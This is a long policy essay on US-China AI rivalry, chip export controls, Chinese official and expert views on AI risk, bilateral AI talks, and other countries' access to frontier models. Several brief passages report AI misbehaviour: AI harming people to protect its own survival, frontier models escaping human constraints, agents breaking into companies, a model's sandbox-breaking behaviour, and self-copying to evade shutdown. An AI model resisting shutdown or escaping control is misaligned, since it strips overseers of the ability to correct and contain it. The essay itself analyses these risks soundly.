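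Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. It seems unlikely that anyone would prefer a war over AI. But Amodei's case for a large lead assumes that China will mostly accept falling behind, and he needs a reason to expect that.

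Milder kinds of retaliation have already started. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided buying the Nvidia H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell, so as to develop its own chip industry. It can also restrict exports of the rare earths that go into precision-guided missiles and drones. In 2025 the two governments agreed on a truce in which China kept exporting rare earths and America cut tariffs. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, so each country can put pressure on the other.

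### Whether pressure helps a deal

Supporters of the controls say the controls help bring China into negotiations. Anthropic argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies should aim to be 12 to 24 months ahead, and that a lead would make it easier to engage with Chinese safety experts. The reasoning is that a country has little incentive to accept limits while it expects to win, and that an agreement becomes more attractive if it cannot catch up.

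An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose China's leaders score each outcome by how bad it would be for them, with a global catastrophe scoring 100.

| | The United States slows down | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China slows down** | 5 | 45 |
| **China races** | 10 | 20 |

If both countries race, the score is 20 instead of 5 because a catastrophe is more likely. The 45 is for the outcome China fears most, in which it slows down, the United States doesn't, and American AI dominates the world. With these scores, China would prefer to slow down if it knew that the United States would (5 is better than 10), and to race if it knew that the United States would race (20 is better than 45). It should slow down only if it is more than about 83% sure that the United States will too.

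Now suppose that the chip controls would stay in place after an agreement and leave China permanently behind, which China counts as 10 extra points of harm. Slowing down together would then bring China 15 points of harm, more than the 10 it would suffer by racing while the United States slowed down. China would do better by racing whatever the United States did, so even complete trust would not produce a deal.

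Much tighter controls might rescue the deal by making racing less useful. If China had so few chips that racing against a slower America scored 18 instead of 10, slowing down together would be worthwhile again, but China would have to be about 90% sure that the Americans would slow down too. If the United States also promised to lift the controls once China agreed to slow down, the score for slowing down together would return to 5, and China would need to be only about two-thirds sure, which is less than it needed with no controls at all.

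Real leaders don't calculate like this, and a wider American lead might also raise the 45, which would make China more cautious. But the example shows why so much depends on whether the controls are negotiable. China has a reason to agree if doing so would end the controls, but if they will continue anyway, it has a reason to build its own chips.

The history of arms control fits this fairly well. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under international control but meant to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. In 1979, NATO announced that it would station new missiles in Europe unless the Soviets agreed to limits. The missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks, and in 1987 both sides agreed to scrap that class of weapon. NATO's pressure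 probably helped, partly because the Americans were willing to give up the missiles.

Falcucci writes in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei's essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Those talks produced agreements in 1972 between two governments that had thousands of warheads pointed at each other, so they are good evidence that enemies can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other. They are weaker evidence for getting far ahead before negotiating. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up by 1972, so both sides could accept a freeze without either being left far behind.

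Amodei may not be willing to trade the controls away. He wants them because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to dominate democracies, and it could still do so later if it agreed to slow down now. His earlier plan offered other countries a share of AI's benefits, but Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, expects that plan to end with AI defeating censorship and the Chinese people bringing about democratic reforms. Many people would welcome that, but the Party would have to negotiate an agreement whose foreign supporters expect it to end the Party's rule.

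### Military power and medicine

Amodei denies that he wants to keep the Chinese people poor or sick. In the DeepSeek essay he wrote that everyone should benefit from AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that export controls are meant to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance. He intends this as a limit on the policy, and it separates him from someone who simply wants America to be richer than China.

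A chip ban can't distinguish between civilian and military uses of AI. A Shanghai hospital training a model to read scans needs the same kind of chips as a weapons laboratory, and the ban covers both. American companies could still share the benefits by selling AI services to China while keeping the chips at home, but Anthropic refuses to serve customers in China or companies anywhere that are mostly Chinese-owned. Chinese patients could use a drug that Claude helped to discover, once somebody sold it to them, but Chinese researchers can't legally use Claude to discover one. The promise of shared benefits is therefore mostly about the future for now.

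Defenders could answer that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Governments restrict exports of many goods that have both civilian and military uses, and the civilian uses don't make the military ones harmless. That seems right, so the case for the controls depends on how much they reduce the military danger and how much ordinary Chinese people lose. Bauschard points out that a better model isn't enough for military domination, since drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews. But China has many factories, so better software might be what it lacks.

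### How large a lead is enough

Amodei's budget argument makes sense only if the United States eventually decides that its lead is big enough to let it slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, heard several people in Washington say that stricter controls would make America more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

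One reason is that people keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some people conclude that it will win at AI. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that China's real shortage is of advanced chips and memory, which extra power stations can't replace. Another worry is that Chinese surveillance produces vast amounts of training data. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web text, and companies gain more and more from a later stage of training that needs specialised data. No American lead will feel safe if every strength of a country of 1.4 billion people counts as a threat to it.

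Other researchers have examined whether the United States could slow down now. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it could, because the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly substitutes for staff, since a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A company that slows down for six months still has its chips afterwards. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis. It estimates that limits on compute or on automated research would eliminate a chunk of American companies' lead but probably not all of it.

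These estimates weaken the argument that America must get further ahead before it can consider slowing down. If the present lead is already big enough, the slowdown needn't wait for new restrictions on China. But the estimates don't justify dropping existing restrictions, because the compute advantage comes partly from the chip controls. Parrack treats the failure of those controls as a serious objection to slowing down. Keeping them would probably make an American slowdown without a treaty safer.

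That is the best argument for Amodei's combination of policies, and it also suggests how to judge them. If the United States tightened its controls and then slowed down, it would have used its lead for the purpose Amodei gives. If it tightened them year after year but always found a reason not to slow down, the policy would be containment in practice, however sincere Amodei was about safety.

### What hostile language does

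Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in a letter to The Straits Times that Amodei could have asked for the same controls in less alarming words. Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after being called authoritarian and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study that found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. Falcucci admits that the study was about the public, not the leaders who make the decisions. But a treaty with China might need votes in the Senate, and senators notice what the public thinks of China.

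Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, and suggests talking instead about dangers that both countries recognise. Amodei would lose little by doing this, since a warning about AI agents taking over the internet should frighten Beijing as much as Washington and doesn't require him to characterise either government. But he is also trying to persuade an American administration that already thinks slowing down would help China. If he said nothing about the Chinese threat, his opponents would say he had forgotten about it.

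The language also reaches the people who build China's models. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. The post, which went viral in China, compared Anthropic having permanent control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive. It says Chinese AI researchers, who know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China, are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates that community.

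Liu had other reasons to distrust Anthropic, including that Liu believes everyone should have cheap access to the best AI, so politer essays wouldn't have won Liu over. But Liu's post makes much the same argument as Amodei's essay. Liu dislikes the race, expects others to keep going regardless, and keeps building because the wrong people might otherwise end up in control.

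## Do Chinese officials and researchers share the concern about AI risk?

Several prominent Chinese scientists have worried for years about losing control of AI, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. This makes it harder to believe some critics' claim that AI safety is a Western worry that Americans want to impose on everyone else. It also makes it harder to believe the claim, made by many opponents of a slowdown, that China would never cooperate and the United States would end up slowing down alone. It is less clear how much this worry matters to the Chinese government compared with its other concerns.

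### What Chinese scientists have said

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements about extreme risks by scientists and policymakers in both countries. For China, they started with the usual Chinese term for general AI, which led them to other terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized statements by officials and by academics at institutions that advise officials.

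Some Chinese experts describe much the same dangers as American experts do. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In 2020, a year before Anthropic was founded, Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall (China's system for blocking foreign websites), warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

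The study can't show how common such views are. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have found some agreement even if most Chinese experts dismissed the idea. They say that their search wasn't systematic, and they describe the scholars who fear for humanity's existence as an influential minority. But a minority is enough to refute the claim that only Westerners have this fear.

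Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been one of the bluntest Chinese researchers on AI risk. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In another statement that year, which Wasil and Durgin quote, he said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He asked why it should treat people kindly if people can't treat other forms of life kindly, and concluded that humans, not AI, are the biggest obstacle to living alongside AI.

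Zeng's argument differs from the usual American one, which treats the goals of AI as an engineering problem. Zeng may be right that people set a bad example, but even if they were kinder, they would still have no way to check a model's goals.

Chinese state media give these fears some coverage. China Daily published an interview, which appears in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, about the danger that a superintelligence might be "super-malevolent" rather than "super-altruistic". The newspaper added that the views weren't necessarily its own.

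### What the government says

Xi Jinping has spoken about human control of AI in general terms. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, according to People's Daily. At the White House on 24 September, he said China and the United States had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

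Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called on 15 September for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities released a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. The new version updates the government's classification of risks and recommends safeguards.

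"Human control" could mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over, or just making sure that a person answers for what a chatbot writes. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was much more specific in an essay of 13 September for a magazine run by the internet regulator. He listed six dangers, which JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, gives at length:

- "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes and fake accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the political system.
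- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies can use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data abroad by typing it into foreign products.
- Countries that are ahead in AI use national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolise standards.
- Biased or opaque algorithms can damage public trust, and the law can't keep up with them.
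- AI is changing warfare, as the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel showed.

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* points out that the fourth of the six AI risks listed by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is a criticism of the United States, although Chen didn't name the country. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his remedies include a platform for monitoring AI risks, stricter security reviews and more research on Chinese chips.

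The list does not include human extinction or an AI that escapes control. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, takes this as a sign that Beijing is more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), thinks Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission.

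They are probably right about Beijing's priorities, but Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the Party's rule, so his list might have looked much the same even if other officials were deeply afraid of superintelligence. An American spy chief writing about AI would probably also write at length about Chinese hackers.

Two months later, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), a writer using the name Qing Yuan says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also says that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. These claims are close to what MIRI's researchers say.

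*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the language in Qing Yuan's article the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long article. Qing Yuan introduces it as more alarming than the dangers listed just before it, which include deepfakes of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. But most of the article is about other problems, such as 87% of large models being concentrated in a few rich countries, and the export controls and exclusive clubs that Qing Yuan blames for destroying trust.

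The rest of the state press did not change its tone either. In late November, the Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* attacked an American opinion article that predicted a Chinese panic over AI. The Global Times piece describes the Chinese discussion as "clear-eyed" and ridicules the American debate about whether to "arbitrarily" slow AI down.

Qing Yuan's proposals are also mild compared with the warning. The article calls for "red lines" and for keeping AI under human control, but a follow-up on Qiushi's website recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief coordination.

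Working together on floods might build some trust, and it is a possible first step for governments that can't agree on anything harder. But it doesn't directly address the danger of an AI that escapes control. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within a year, there may not be time to build trust this way first.

Chinese officials also want the United Nations to take the lead, which would give developing countries a say. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the state's Academy of Social Sciences. Liao wants shared security protocols, but also complains that a few rich countries and companies control the best algorithms, chips and data. Chinese officials seem to regard both loss of control over AI and American dominance as dangers, but they write far more about American dominance.

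### Doubts in the industry

People who build AI in China are often more dismissive of AI risk than the government is. Lily Kuo of The New York Times reported in September 2026 that many people in China find American doomsday warnings remote and Western. In her article, republished in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), she suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting whoever was responsible.

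Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?* includes more of her interviews. Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, told her that officials can cut off a whole city's electricity at once, so it is hard to convince them that something living in a computer is frightening. Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety at Tsinghua, said that most people in the industry think the technology is at an early stage, are more interested in the opportunities, and ignore the possibility of AI getting out of control.

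The Chinese state has more power to shut things down than most governments. A blackout might well stop a model running in a Chinese data centre, but it wouldn't stop one that had already copied itself to servers abroad, or one that gave officials no reason to suspect it. Kuo's report cites China's pandemic lockdowns as a reason for the Party's confidence, but the coronavirus had reached Thailand before the government locked down Wuhan.

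Liang Fang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Kuo that Chinese culture treats humans as part of nature, and that people therefore see AI more as a companion than as a threat to their existence. A Chinese blogger made the related point that China has no tradition of stories like *Frankenstein*. Culture may affect which stories people find persuasive, but it can't explain why Zeng and Fang Binxing came to the opposite conclusion, or why many American engineers who grew up with *Frankenstein* dismiss the danger.

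Other people in Chinese technology are more suspicious of the warnings, calling them "fear marketing" or a trick to stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy. They have some reason to, since the companies giving the warnings are still building the technology, but the warnings could be true even if they also serve as marketing.

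Some Chinese writers take AI risk seriously. Huxiu's *AI发展警告：人类不再是地球上最聪明的存在* (2026), an essay on a popular Chinese technology site, compares humanity's future with that of Native Americans after the European conquest. Its author grants that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only safe guardian of a dangerous technology, but finds it hard to keep treating the danger as science fiction when the people raising the alarm include those who build the models and those who work to make them safe.

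Chinese companies are working towards AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes self-improvement as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now expect AI as capable as a person, but not far more capable. That would explain much of their calm, because switching off a dangerous AI seems a reasonable plan if it is no smarter than the person switching it off.

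### Safety and censorship

Critics of cooperation argue that the Chinese government largely means censorship when it talks about AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for the security of the Party's rule as well as protection against accidents.

In 2024, China's main cybersecurity standards committee issued a set of requirements that combine concern about AI risk with political control of content. The committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told them to suspend any user who enters three "illegal" or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in one day. Its list of the main security risks includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

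Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that, in practice, the overwhelming majority of the work companies do for Chinese regulators concerns political and social content. In 2023 some companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Making a model refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square does not make it less likely to escape, so China's strict AI rules are weak evidence that Beijing shares the fear of catastrophe.

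However, the delays of 2023 are evidence against the idea that Beijing would never hold its own companies back. It did so when it was worried enough, although advocates would say it was worried about the wrong thing. Sheehan thinks the same system of tests and approvals could deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks once the Party sees them as an equal threat. Beijing also has other rules to build on. Minval reports that companies must register their models and label AI-generated content.

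Chinese and American experts share much more vocabulary on technical subjects than on political ones. Both discuss intelligence explosions, deception and self-replication, and a test of whether a model can copy itself to another server would work equally well in either country. But Qing Yuan's article combines "safety" with objections to defining national security too broadly, which is a complaint about American export controls.

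An agreement would therefore have to name the capabilities it covers. If it promised only that AI would be "safe and controllable", Beijing could count its censorship as compliance with a text that American negotiators had signed.

### Talks between the two countries

Scientists have gone further than governments in naming the dangers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers from China and the West. In 2023, participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and asked governments to set red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. In 2024, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Wasil and Durgin list Ya-Qin Zhang, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio among the major signatories. Chinese scientists also signed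 the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

These statements are not binding, but they show that experts from both countries can agree on fairly specific demands. The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments agreed to in 2023, is vaguer. In it, China, the United States and 27 other countries acknowledged that substantial risks might come from misuse or "unintended issues of control".

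Cooperation can also happen without diplomacy. In September 2026 Calif, a small Californian security company, showed that its researchers could use AI tools to build an attack that took over a WeChat account in seconds. The victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. More than a billion people use WeChat, including for payments. Thorbecke reports that Calif told Tencent, WeChat's owner, about the flaws and that Tencent's engineers quickly fixed them. Both companies wanted the flaws fixed and neither had to give anything up, which makes this kind of cooperation much easier than agreeing to slow AI development.

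Trump and Xi took a small step during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, when they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, not because the talks are about AI far beyond human ability. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used the term AI.

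An incident channel could still be useful. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. A call explaining what had happened might prevent retaliation, if Chinese officials believed it.

The agreement didn't limit what either country could build. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought America was leading China by at least a year and said he didn't want to open up American technology.

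Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Qing Yuan's article appeared. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden made a similar promise in November 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither Trump nor Bessent explained what the guardrails would be, and jacquesthibs notes that the short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail.

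China has agreed to talk about AI risk but hasn't accepted any limit on its most powerful models. No one knows whether it would accept one, because Trump has ruled out the American slowdown that China would presumably want in return.

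## What would AI limits mean for countries that have no frontier models?

Nearly all frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, so a serious slowdown would depend mostly on those two governments, and other countries would have to accept the result. Some critics in those other countries argue that limits on advanced AI would preserve the current ranking of states, because the countries that already have powerful AI would decide how much everyone else could have. India made the same complaint about nuclear weapons.

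### "Nuclear apartheid"

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to get one. In exchange, the five promise to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, although the five still had their weapons.

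India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) defended the tests a few months later. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five nuclear powers safer. He pointed out that those powers and their allies had nuclear protection while Africa and southern Asia had none, and called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He wrote that India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. India had been proposing disarmament since the 1950s, and the nuclear powers had rejected most of its proposals.

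A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian replied that India was safer before the tests than it had been ten years earlier, and that these principles were not the real reason for the tests. Pakistan held its own tests two weeks after India's. Singh was right that the treaty was unequal, but acting on his complaint left South Asia with two openly nuclear-armed rivals, so an unequal rule can be better than no rule.

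Part of the complaint also applies to AI, because a limit favours whoever passed it before it took effect. If governments capped new training runs tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the models they have, and an Indian company couldn't legally build an equal one. India would also lose more under the cap than it would by giving up nuclear weapons. A country doesn't need nuclear weapons for medicine, but the same AI model that finds security holes can also search for new drugs.

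However, Singh's argument depended on the bomb protecting its owner. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, owning one wouldn't protect India or America, so "equal security" isn't available. That leaves Singh's other option, in which everyone stops, which is roughly what MIRI and PauseAI want. His argument for having the weapon fits today's hacking models better, since they do help whoever has them.

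### The AI Diffusion Framework

The closest thing to a nuclear-style hierarchy in AI was an American rule on chip exports, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Joe Biden's administration published it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

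| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland | A cap for each country |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

The cap for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, through 2027. A government could double it by reaching an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count toward the cap. A company from a middle-tier country that met strict security requirements could get about 320,000 chips outside the national cap by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

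The cap of 50,000 chips was more than most middle-tier countries needed. That many chips would have cost roughly $1.25 billion, and India was then planning a national supercomputer with 10,000. *Computational Resource Control* (2025) concedes that the cap exceeded most of these countries' needs, though MP-IDSA, the Indian defence think tank behind the paper, objects to the "new hierarchies of access".

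The cap would have become tighter over time, because the computing power it allowed would have stayed the same while countries in the top tier could have kept adding more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculates that 50,000 H100s provide as much computing power as about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 of the chips available in 2027.

CSIS says the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule put the frontier at 10^26 calculations for training a model, several times what GPT-4 took. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10^26 in about two months. A country that put its whole allowance in one place and used it only for this could therefore have trained a model at the frontier of early 2025. The cap would have held countries back mainly because it stayed fixed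 while the frontier advanced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the official reason for the rule as the risk from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. A more immediate worry was that China could get around the chip controls by renting data centres in other countries or buying through shell companies. Washington also wanted to use chips as leverage. It had already made G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese firms and remove its Huawei equipment before it could get Nvidia's chips. That took months of negotiation, and the new rule would have made such bargains routine.

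CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most from the rule. The country's promising data centre industry was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, which would have made Malaysia the third-largest host in the world. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 of those megawatts, which was a good example of the problem the rule was meant to fix.

The European Commission complained immediately, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion* summarises an article predicting a world of AI "haves" and "have nots", sorted by their willingness to side with America against China. Defenders of the rule replied that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI anyway. CSIS answers that telling a country it was never going to win is quite different from saying "you are not allowed to try".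 That seems right, and it explains why a cap few countries would have reached could still cause resentment.

Safety advocates supported the rule to different degrees. Amodei praised its approach in a Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, a former security adviser to Trump. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and to lower how many chips middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, though it also wanted to let countries with secure data centres buy more. But Carnegie describes the rule's supporters as a broad coalition of China hawks, most of whom weren't campaigning about AI catastrophe. The rule also let American companies train models of any size, which is what MIRI and PauseAI most want to prevent.

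The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. It told officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In 2026 the Commerce Department called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports.

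The hierarchy among countries outlasted the rule. ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* notes that the Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the cap would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. To get some of its chips, the country had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The Commerce Department then considered making similar terms standard for the largest orders from any country, including close allies. The move from Biden's tiers to Trump's deals shifted the advantage from countries that Washington trusted to countries with a lot of money, so a country that can't afford $1.25 billion of chips gains little from it.

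### What people asked for in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began with a 2023 meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Brookings (2026) describes a shift in the global agenda from safety towards spreading AI and using it for development. The summit's final declaration, which is non-binding, says AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", as quoted in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China all signed it, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

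Shrivastav (2026), in *New Delhi Architectures a 'Global South' Blueprint for Sovereign AI*, sees a growing consensus among developing nations that the main risk of AI is missing the chance to use it, and calls the dangers of frontier models hypothetical. That description is hard to defend after a summer in which AI agents broke into companies. But a government short of teachers and doctors could take those dangers seriously and still worry more about going without AI.

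Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) objects that safety discussions often ignore "the immediate harms prevalent in our regions", such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It calls for developers to be accountable for such harms from a system's design until after its release. It also describes the summit's commitments as "minimal and operationally thin", with no new alliance of middle powers.

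Safety advocates would find it easier to satisfy the African researchers than Shrivastav. The researchers want developers to test their models and answer for the damage, which is much of what advocates want, though the researchers include more kinds of damage. Shrivastav mainly fears missing out and wants AI to spread faster, so a pause on frontier models would at least delay some of the hoped-for benefits.

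American officials came to New Delhi offering other countries chips, cloud services and models to build their own "sovereign" AI. Events over the next few months made that offer look less reliable.

### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that none of them was Indian. The Indian government started negotiating for access, asked banks to strengthen their defences, and told its cybersecurity agencies to move quickly to secure systems such as power grids.

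At the beginning of June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model. Fewer than ten were Indian, according to the sources in Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Ten days later, an American order barred all foreigners from Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

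Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only for a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). S Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that India still wanted access but "we cannot wait for that process". His ministry had begun testing critical software with other models, which he considered 60–70% as capable (Financial Express, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). In September, Anthropic limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to some American organisations, according to tbreak (2026).

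Access has since become easier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that organisations can now apply for the November version through a verification programme. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted use of its best hacking models for vetted researchers, companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

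Vetting the users of these models is reasonable, since Mythos took only 31 minutes in one of Anthropic's tests to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. That risk justifies checking what an organisation does and how well it protects its access, and an Indian power company might pass such a check more easily than some American ones. Nationality is a much cruder test. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer quoted by the Financial Express, says India "should not settle for discretionary access" and wants the same treatment as American allies, or at least published criteria. Anthropic and Washington would lose little by publishing criteria, unless they want to use access as leverage in negotiations.

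Countries without access still get some of the benefit. When Mozilla uses Mythos to find bugs in Firefox, users in Lagos get the same update as users in Boston. The benefit doesn't reach software that a country wrote for itself, such as the system that runs its power grid or pays its pensions. To find the flaws in those systems, someone the country trusts to examine them needs access to the model.

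### Chinese models as a way out

An open-weight model offers more independence, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on an Indian server. The Financial Express reports that Indian companies are increasingly considering two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which are cheaper and which they can adapt and run on their own machines. Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant, warns in the same article that Washington might see widespread use of these models as a geopolitical signal.

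The Diffusion Framework would probably have encouraged countries without frontier models to use Chinese ones. It restricted exports of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight models, and CSIS predicted that middle-tier countries would use the exemption as an "escape hatch", with China as the main supplier. Policies that make American AI hard to get are therefore likely to help Chinese developers abroad, even if they slow those developers down at home.

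But this independence is limited, because India would still need chips to run the models and would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. A model trained under Chinese censorship may also give unreliable answers about topics such as the border dispute between India and China.

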